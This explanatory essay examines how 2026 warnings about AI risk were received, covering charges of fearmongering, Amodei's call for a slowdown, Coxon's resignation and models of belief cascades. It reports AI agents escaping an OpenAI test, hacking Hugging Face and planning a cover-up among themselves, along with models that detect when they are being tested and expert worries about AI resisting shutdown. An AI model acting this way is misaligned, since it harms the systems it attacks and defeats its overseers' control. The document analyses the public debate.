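# Fearmongering or sounding the alarm: how public warnings about AI are received

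## What is being claimed when a warning about AI is called fearmongering?

Researchers, executives and campaigners have warned the public about artificial intelligence (AI) for almost as long as the field has existed. Veiga (2026), in the Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, recounts that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would one day take over from people. Within ten years, fellow mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned that intelligent machines would pursue goals of their own and that nobody would be able to stop them. The warnings of the 2020s cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass unemployment, biased decisions and, at the most extreme, human extinction. Some listeners consider such warnings responsible, while others call them fearmongering, a word people use to make several different accusations.

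On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must hold back the capabilities of their models so that work on safety has time to catch up. According to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'*, he was convinced because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in July, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test at the rival company OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, picked out Amodei's most concrete fear, that in six months to a year a more capable swarm of agents might be able to seize "the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

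That same day Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, thanked Amodei for his "leadership on AI safety" (ANI, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). Two days later President Donald Trump responded to the same text by writing that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and telling a Los Angeles conference, by speakerphone, that talk of AI taking over was "all a hoax" (Raj, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*, 2026).

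Even friendly readers changed Amodei's warning when they repeated it. The Indian Express editorial *Let AI safety catch up* described the industry's leaders as warning of "a serious risk to humanity in as little as six months to a year". Amodei had given that interval for a takeover of the internet, and he had estimated the damage in dollars. Readers need to know which event a warning concerns, on what condition, and by when before they can judge whether it is sound or hysterical.

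### The words in use

A warning is a statement that something harmful may happen unless someone acts. Unlike a simple forecast, it includes a condition and usually a request. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, gave a conditional warning in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) on TVW, Washington State's public-affairs channel. He said that building such an AI using today's techniques, and knowing only what researchers know today, would "go catastrophically wrong". The fact that nothing has gone catastrophically wrong so far does not answer this warning, because it is about what would happen if such systems were built.

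Hype is public talk that raises expectations of a technology beyond what the evidence supports. People usually use the word for hopeful talk, but exaggerated fears also fit the definition. A frame is a way of presenting or hearing a message as a particular kind of thing, such as a safety alert or a sales pitch. A single article can contain two frames. The headline of the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) presents the companies as giving a warning, and the first sentence raises the question of what they have to gain.

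An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Few disasters qualify. People could recover from a crash of the whole internet, so Amodei's sentence about the swarm is not an existential claim, though some people who replied assumed it was.

The shorthand for such claims is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. The congressman Ro Khanna, who thought Amodei's plan far too weak, publicly asked him for his p(doom). These figures often measure different things. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which a senator quoted Amodei's figure, a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which specifies neither an event nor a date. Newsbeast's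 *Μπορεί η AI να γίνει η αιτία της καταστροφής του ανθρώπινου είδους;*, a Greek digest of Guardian reporting, includes the view of Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute. She doubts that any such number has scientific value, because nobody can at present confirm or refute the scenarios behind it. Her objection also applies to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said there is "a 0% chance" that 2030 brings the end of the world.

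Speakers in this debate are also called doomers or accelerationists. Doomer is a mostly hostile name for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. Amodei complains in his September essay that talking about risk gets Anthropic accused of "doomerism", yet he had used the word against others in January. He said then that doomerism had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and criticized its exaggerated language, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi accused him of "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible and sees most warnings as obstacles. Huang fits this label only partly. "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should," he told CBS.

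Many people fit neither label. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe a popular caricature in which one camp cares about the harm AI already does, such as discrimination, and thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified, while the other cares mainly about extinction and thinks the excitement is justified. They argue that real opinions overlap and divide in many more ways. Still, the caricature helps correct the common mistake of assuming that everyone who calls extinction talk fearmongering wants to speed AI up. Some of them don't, and want firmer rules for it.

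### Four charges in one word

Bristow and colleagues also report that people worried about extinction say their critics use words like "fearmongering" and "alarmism" in place of arguments. The complaint is fair when critics don't specify what they mean. Calling a warning fearmongering can mean that it is false, out of proportion to the evidence, insincere, or harmful, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

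Huang made all four charges in one interview, in response to Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic a few days before Amodei's essay had set off the September argument. Besides the "0% chance", CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* quotes him as saying that such predictions are "not grounded in science" and that scaring people is "irresponsible". Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports the remaining charge, that the people giving the warnings have ulterior motives. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, makes similar charges in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He says that the existential warnings are nonsense, the fear is exaggerated, the motive is partly to get attention, and the likely result is bad policy.

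The first possible claim is that the warning is false, meaning that the danger it describes does not exist. Often this becomes clear only late. Lewis relies on a list of predicted disasters that did not happen, including the "age of famine" that the New Republic announced in 1964. He also cites a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time. Lewis counts this as a miss because Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years, but the example weakens his argument. The pandemic came almost at once, and a listener who had prepared for it would have been glad of the advice. Amodei's window for the swarm runs from March to September 2027, so in December 2026 it is too early to know whether his warning is false.

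Whether a warning is proportionate depends on what the speaker had reason to believe at the time, not on whether it comes true. A doctor who sees a measles-like rash on three children and alerts the school has given a proportionate warning even if the tests come back negative. Gary Marcus, a professor and longtime critic of AI, argued that Amodei's internet claim was disproportionate. He pointed to an assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which one of Anthropic's advanced models could break into only small, poorly defended systems without human help. The assessment is relevant, but it tested a model that already exists, and Amodei was talking about the next 6–12 months. Their dispute is largely over how fast capabilities grow.

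Critics often treat whether a warning was false and whether it was out of proportion as the same question. Their favourite example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous for general release. Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) notes that Amodei was then OpenAI's research director and adds that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization". The same article lists OpenAI's worries as fake news, impersonation and spam. The survival of civilisation has no bearing on whether those worries were reasonable on the evidence of 2019.

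Some accusations of fearmongering claim that the speaker is insincere. Huang said that end-of-the-world talk from the people building the technology made "no sense", and concluded that they must have other reasons for it. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, raised the same apparent contradiction in a letter of 5 October, asking how Amodei could invite Americans to invest in Anthropic while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who had just left a safety team at Anthropic, as writing that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place". Someone who believes this can build the technology and sincerely fear it, even if the belief is mistaken or convenient.

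Showing that people gain from a warning does not show that they are insincere. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* observes that Elon Musk and the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried kept their names in the press by predicting an AI apocalypse, but adds that "they might actually believe it, too". A warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find unknown flaws in a range of operating systems and browsers, and let only chosen companies use it, The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* treated the announcement as salesmanship ahead of a share listing. The same column called the company's evidence "unsettling" and accepted that the model could cause havoc in the wrong hands. People can also have an interest in dismissing warnings. Nvidia's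 shares fell 3.4% on 14 September on fears that a slowdown would cut spending, which gives Huang a reason to wish the warnings away but doesn't show whether he is right.

The last charge is that the warning does more damage than silence would have. Even a true warning can do this. Someone who correctly announces that one bank is insolvent may start a run that ruins other, sound banks. Critics of AI warnings disagree sharply about what the damage is. The investor Gavin Baker says Amodei's warnings have helped to fuel an American backlash, particularly against data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Huang suspects that the companies want relief from laws that already bind them. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of extinction pushes aside present dangers such as AI in weapons. Baker thinks the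 warnings make life too hard for the industry, while Shoker thinks they make it too comfortable. Both could be partly right about different audiences, but the charge can't be checked unless the critic says what the damage is.

People make some of the four charges without making others. Huang called Coxon courageous, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, but rejected the prediction, so he accused Coxon of being wrong but not of lying. A reply to one charge may also not answer another. Amodei told Baker that his messaging had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits", which addresses proportion, but a balanced message can still cause a backlash. His second reply, that the hostility comes from a general distrust of companies and governments, does answer Baker's point because it offers a different cause.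 Some objections to a warner fall outside the four charges. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the AI industry police itself.

### What "sounding the alarm" takes for granted

The more flattering phrase, "sounding the alarm", also makes claims. It implies that the danger is real, that the person giving the warning knows something the rest of us don't, and that there is still time to act. Reporters use it almost without noticing these implications. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) says that technology experts "sounded the alarm" and, a few lines later, that Trump called the whole thing a hoax.

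In 2026, a neutral reading of the evidence doesn't fully support either side on whether the danger is real. Veiga found no consensus on how likely an AI catastrophe is. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, advised by more than 100 independent experts, finds that today's systems show early signs of some of the abilities relevant to a loss of control, but not at levels that would allow one. It calls the risk "unusually ambiguous".

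Insiders' strongest claim to be believed is their special knowledge. Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at Metropolitan State University of Denver, argued in Denver7's *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat* that people in the laboratories deserve some credence because they see startling developments before anyone else does. That is a good reason to believe them about what the systems can do, but a poorer reason to believe them about whether power grids, governments and armies would fail to cope, which no one learns by training a model. Insiders also disagree. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an unstoppable takeover are overblown and names centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. Blaze Media is hostile to Coxon, but it reasonably argues that because his old job lends him credibility, he should say which decisions endangered people and what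 evidence shows it.

A warning is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Amodei argued that there is, writing that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions. The Indian Express saw "a precious window" for regulators and thought the executives' motives "beside the point". But one can accept the danger and the deadline and still reject the plan. Khanna wanted to ban self-improving AI and impose criminal penalties, and Downes doubted that the proposed measures matched the risk. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found interpretations of the essay ranging from a marketing ploy before a share sale to a call for pacing when only a complete halt would be enough.

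### One premise under the hopes and the fears

Hype and alarm about AI can rest on the same belief that the technology is powerful. Amodei opens his essay with the promise that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, then turns to the dangers with the words "because it is such a powerful technology, these risks are serious". Trump shares the belief, having said that AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, but he draws only the optimistic conclusion. People who doubt that AI is so powerful reject both the promises and the warnings. To them, a frightening forecast looks like another advertisement. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and presents them as dangers.

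Doubts about powerful AI were easier to hold in 2023, when New Lines Magazine compared a chatbot to a phone's autocorrect and pointed out that neither is conscious. Three years later, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, and they did not need to be conscious to do it. The evidence for powerful AI has grown, which strengthens the case for taking both the hopes and the fears about it seriously.

Predictions of disaster and predictions of cures both assume that AI will be powerful, but each needs a further assumption. The warnings assume that people will fail to control the technology in time, and Scher's case rests on the claim that "we don't know how to do that safely". The promised cures depend on companies delivering them, and in August Amodei conceded that companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". A listener can therefore find the same speaker's hopes inflated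 and fears well founded, or the reverse.

### Chronology

The main warnings and replies up to December 2026 are these:

- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2014: Elon Musk posts that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons.
- 2019: OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: Researchers and executives rank extinction risk from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
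- January 2026: Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology*.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts Mythos to chosen companies.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face hack.
- July 2026: Thousands of AI company employees sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.
- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slowdown.
- 14 September 2026: Trump calls the danger a hoax.
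- 5 October 2026: Moreno accuses Amodei of an "alarmist approach".
- November 2026: TVW reports that Trump has opted for voluntary government screening of the most advanced models over a mandate.

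## Why did one resignation in 2026 reach 100 million views when earlier warnings did not?

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September argument, was almost unknown to the public before it. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile based partly on an interview with him, he was 27 and British, had won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had tried commodity trading before joining OpenAI in 2023. There he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He was not a campaigner, and Will DePue, a former colleague, remembered a "normal researcher" with the usual concerns.

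Accounts of his time at Anthropic vary. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he spent three years "at both Anthropic and OpenAI", which could be misread as three years at each. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that distrusts him, put his time at Anthropic at "five months maximum". The best evidence is his own statement, in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, where he spent most of the three years.

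### The post and the reply

On Tuesday 8 September, just before 8 p.m. in New York, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story about Coxon's departure. Within 20 minutes he announced it himself on X, from an account he had hardly used. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and the self-improving kind would design its own successors. He added that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

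Much of the coverage oversimplified Coxon's argument. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Like Joe Benton, the safety researcher who had just left Anthropic, Coxon thought that researchers keep going because they fear their competitors, and he added that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such technology. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also said that models recognising when researchers are testing them was now "just a daily fact" of the work.

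Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied quickly enough that Stanciuc quoted him within about eight hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote; "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his figure of more than 10% within a decade and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. In the same post he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself.

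Coxon's "end of the decade" means around 2030, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, so Hubinger's figure doesn't show what odds he would give for Coxon's deadline. Coxon was also describing what other people believe, whereas Hubinger was giving his own estimate. Many people who shared the posts merged them into a single prediction.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic also backed Coxon's account, as did Benton, who called it "broadly accurate". By Wednesday Coxon had a Wikipedia article. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously, and senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz were soon talking about the danger. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) describes a group chat of reporters, none of whom cover technology, in which an arts reporter asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

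Others asked for evidence. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Coxon would accept Krietzberg's point, since he rejects the label of whistleblower and says he only repeated in public what researchers discuss among themselves. The size of the response is harder to explain because his post contained almost no news.

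MPR News carried an Associated Press report that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the figure counts views. X adds a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, even if that person has seen it before or scrolls past without reading, so the number of people must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Views rose to 142 million about a day and a half after the post, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and to more than 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September, when Forlini's article appeared.

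### The warnings that came before

More senior people had already said much the same thing. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts at least four such episodes since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI and later won him a Nobel prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He had thought that AI with general, human-like abilities was decades away, but he no longer did. He estimates the danger at 10–20%, which some reports describe as the chance of "catastrophe" and others as the chance of extinction.

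In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's project on controlling superintelligence, resigned, complaining that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left the same month. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with the words "the world is in peril" and drew roughly 1 million views in 48 hours. On X, Coxon's post drew more than 20 times as many views as Leike's and, over a shorter period, about 140 times as many as Sharma's.

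The last of the earlier warnings was a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. A copy of the list saved that day, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

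The signatories asked for less than the title might suggest. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, especially for when AI systems start designing their successors. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party checking that everyone complied.

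Nobody can compare the letter's reach with Coxon's by views, because people signed the letter on a website. Lichtenberg compares the political responses instead, and finds that none of the earlier episodes drew a response close to the one Coxon's did.

### What had changed by September

Hubinger's support is the most common explanation. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the warning became "vastly more explosive" once he backed it. Readers can dismiss an unknown employee who quits after four months as a crank or a malcontent, but that is harder to do with the person in charge of the problem when he agrees and stays in his job. Lichtenberg also lists Hubinger's support among the concrete differences from earlier cases.

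Hubinger's rank can't be the whole reason. The signatories of the July letter included his own chief executive, and Hinton outranks everyone involved. Hubinger was also plainer. He gave a number, a timeframe and the words "kill all humans", while the letter was about tools and governance. How much he added is uncertain, because he replied so early that both posts spread during the same night. Only an hour-by-hour count of views could separate his effect from Coxon's.

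Coxon attributed his statement's reach to events, telling Wired that it was "basically a question of timing", according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. The Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI had disclosed in July, gave the public a real case of AI acting outside its makers' control. Forlini and her editor gave the same explanation. But the July letter appeared within days of that disclosure, and its signatories did not become household names. The hack may have been necessary for the September reaction, but it was not sufficient.

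Opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, may be a slower-moving cause. Lichtenberg notes that data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google, and that pollsters hardly tracked them a year later, when Leike left OpenAI. Polls by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all show American opinion shifting from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby, more than oppose a nuclear power station. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania,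 one Republican and one Democrat, had welcomed the industry, but over the summer both moved to pause or restrict it.

Someone who objects to a data centre because of an electricity bill has a reason to share a post in which an insider accuses AI companies of recklessness, whether or not they believe AI could cause human extinction. The backlash could therefore have widened Coxon's audience without making anyone better informed about superintelligence.

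The dates fit this account only loosely. If hostility to data centres were the main reason, Sharma's post, which came just as opinion turned, should have done at least as well as Leike's from two years earlier. It got about a sixth of the views. Leike was better known and left in the middle of a public drama at OpenAI, so the comparison isn't clean, but the July letter raises the same difficulty. By then the opposition was large, the security incident was recent and hundreds of serving insiders had signed a warning, yet the surge in attention came six weeks later, when a little-known researcher resigned.

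The message probably explains part of the remaining difference. Leike complained about a company's priorities, Sharma about the state of the world, and the July signatories about missing tools. Coxon said in one sentence who was afraid, what they feared and how soon it might happen. He was also giving up work on building AI, which may have made him more persuasive to outsiders than a safety specialist whose job is to look for risks.

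The rest may be luck, by which I mean nothing more mysterious than who happened to see the post first.

The Daily Wire called the affair an "op" and cited the researcher Parker Thayer, who found that officers of three AI-safety groups had reposted Coxon within 15 minutes. A fund advising Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and an investor in Anthropic, had steered grants to two of the groups and to an affiliate of the third. Coxon denied on Fox News that he had coordinated with anyone. Hindustan Times reported that he decided alone to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and that they quickly spread his statements. An early push from well-connected friends can put a post in many more feeds, but groups like these had been vocal about catastrophe for years without getting any earlier warning to 100 million views.

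The newsletter Interconnects wrote that the discussion had spread further than the most seasoned AI commentators would have predicted. That is a reason to be cautious about the explanations here, which all came after the event. Prospect's writer thought the claims were "nothing new" and said only that they were perhaps "a final straw".

### Belief that feeds on repetition

Two models from social science describe how a small or accidental advantage can grow into a mass reaction. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. Each repetition makes the claim easier to recall, so more people find it believable enough to repeat, and the cycle can continue without new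 evidence.

The September coverage shows how this can happen. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered "Wow. Oh my god." To a viewer this sounded like a second expert confirming the first. But Hinton's own estimate already started at 10%, so his answer repeated the warning and added very little information. Lichtenberg stresses that an availability cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one.

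The information cascade, a model that Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out in 1992, explains how sensible people can end up copying one another. In a simple example, a warning is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and people decide in turn whether to endorse it. Each person has a private signal, such as a hunch, that is right 60% of the time. They can see what earlier people chose but not their signals. Everyone picks the likelier answer and tosses a coin if the evidence balances.

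The first person follows their own signal and is right with probability 0.6. If the second person's signal agrees with the first person's choice, they choose the same. If it disagrees, the evidence balances and the coin decides. That gives three possible results after two people:

| Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) | 0.48 |
| Both wrong | 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) | 0.28 |
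| One of each | the remainder | 0.24 |

Suppose a third person sees two matching choices but has a signal that points the other way. The chance that the first two are right and the third person's signal is wrong is 0.48 × 0.4, or 0.192. The chance that the first two are wrong and the signal is right is 0.28 × 0.6, or 0.168. The odds are 8 to 7 that the first two are right, so the third person ignores the signal and copies them. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied whatever their signal was, so they learn nothing from that choice and copy too. Everyone after them does the same, so a million endorsements contain no more information than the first two.

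If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below one in 1,000. About 37% of cascades (0.28 ÷ 0.76) are wrong, which is barely better than the 40% error rate of one person relying on a private signal. Copying wastes the information that each person holds. If 101 people wrote down their signals without seeing anyone else's, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

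The model also applies to indifference. If the first two people ignore a warning, everyone after them ignores it too, and about 37% of the time they are wrong. The modest response to Leike and Sharma is therefore poor evidence that their warnings were unsound.

In the cascade model, a sound warning is about 1.7 times as likely as an unsound one to end in mass endorsement. Someone who gave a warning a 10% chance of being sound, and then watched everybody endorse it, should raise that to about 16%. A cascade on X probably justifies a smaller increase. Experts disagree about extinction, so an ordinary reader's hunch may be little better than a coin toss, and if hunches were right exactly half the time, the crowd's behaviour would carry no information. People also repost things to mock them or to argue, and a view is not an endorsement. The first people to repost Coxon belonged to one small circle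 and probably shared much of their information.

Someone with much better information can break a cascade. In the model, a third person whose signal is right 90% of the time would follow it even after two people had chosen the opposite. Hubinger had information of that quality about what Anthropic's staff believe, so his reply is strong evidence that Coxon described those beliefs fairly, but weaker evidence that they are correct.

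Critics are wrong to discount a warning because its view count suggests manipulation. The Daily Wire concluded from the post's 150 million views that "some very powerful people" had wanted it to spread. Even if they had, that would not show the warning was unsound, because influential supporters could have spread a sound warning just as widely.

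## Why do informed people hear the same warning so differently?

Millions of people read the same few sentences in the posts by Coxon and Hubinger, and well-informed readers drew opposite conclusions. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* treated the posts as one more sign of real danger and told readers to be afraid and regulate aggressively. An article in Prospect expressed dismay that so few journalists had asked where the claims came from. Both magazines distrust Silicon Valley, so attitudes to the industry don't explain the difference.

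### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, describes how much a warning should change a listener's estimate of a danger. The listener starts with a prior, the probability they gave the danger before hearing the warning. The warning should raise that probability only to the extent that the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't.

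Before hearing a warning, two hypothetical listeners both put the chance of real danger at 5%. Listener A thinks the speaker is 80% likely to warn if the danger is real and 20% likely if it is not. Out of 1,000 cases, the speaker would warn in 40 of the 50 where the danger is real and 190 of the 950 where it is not. The danger is therefore real in 40 of the 230 cases with a warning, so A's estimate rises to about 17%. Listener B thinks the speaker is 80% likely to warn either way. The speaker would then warn in 40 of the dangerous cases and 760 of the safe ones, so the danger is real in 40 of the 800 cases with a warning, and B's estimate stays at 5%.

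A and B agreed about AI beforehand and heard the same words, and neither has made a mistake. They disagree only about the speaker. A warning could even make a listener less worried. Someone who thinks a company facing real danger would tend to keep quiet, and so puts the chance of a warning at 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not, should lower their estimate of the chance of real danger to below 3%.

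In practice, people's judgments of the danger and of the speaker affect each other. Suppose a listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to be candid, as A assumed, or a promoter who would warn regardless, as B assumed. If the listener initially thinks the danger is 5% likely to be real, hearing the warning should lower the chance that the speaker is candid from 50% to 22%. If the listener initially thinks it is 90% likely, that chance should fall only to 48%. The warning makes a sceptic more suspicious of the speaker because candid people rarely raise alarms when the danger is unlikely to be real.

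Bristow and colleagues describe this pattern in the dispute between people who worry about extinction and people who worry about AI's present harms. They argue that the underlying disagreement is about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that it leads to a second disagreement about whether those who voice the fear do so in good faith. A sceptic who thinks uncontrollable AI is unlikely may therefore be reasoning correctly in suspecting a warner's motives. But that suspicion isn't further evidence against the danger, because it came from the sceptic's existing belief that the danger is unlikely.

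### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out why AI experts start from such different priors. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

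Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, four from machine learning and four from research on AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each respondent then read one of four short texts and rated the statements again.

The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls seeing AI as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tended to expect future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, and to think that we could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) built sooner. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. People in the second cluster expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical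 researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The clusters are tendencies, and many people don't fit neatly into either. While 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another named the belief that this is impossible.

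Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. It is the idea that agents with almost any goal will pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

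The evidence for Field's explanation, that sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments, is thin. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and some make a career of it. The reading test fits Field's explanation poorly too. Opinions shifted only slightly whether people read a text by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that never mentioned extinction, and Field couldn't establish that the reading had any effect. People learn little from a few minutes with an excerpt, but if sceptics had lacked only the argument, their opinions should have shifted more.

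The survey came out before the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which gave both clusters the same event to interpret. OpenAI's later disclosure, published with a report by outside researchers it had brought in, described some 1,200 agents that planned the hack and a cover-up on message boards they had built for themselves. The Nation reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of those researchers, felt it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, instead recommended an essay called "Models Don't Go Rogue", which they said dispels the idea that the models had "escaped containment". People who see AI as a tool blame the hack on careless operators, while people who see it as an agent take the hack as a precursor to a takeover.

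### Where the arguments part ways

Surveys record what people believe but not the reasoning behind it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reconstructed that reasoning from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to identify each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two models did each task separately, and a third settled the result. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

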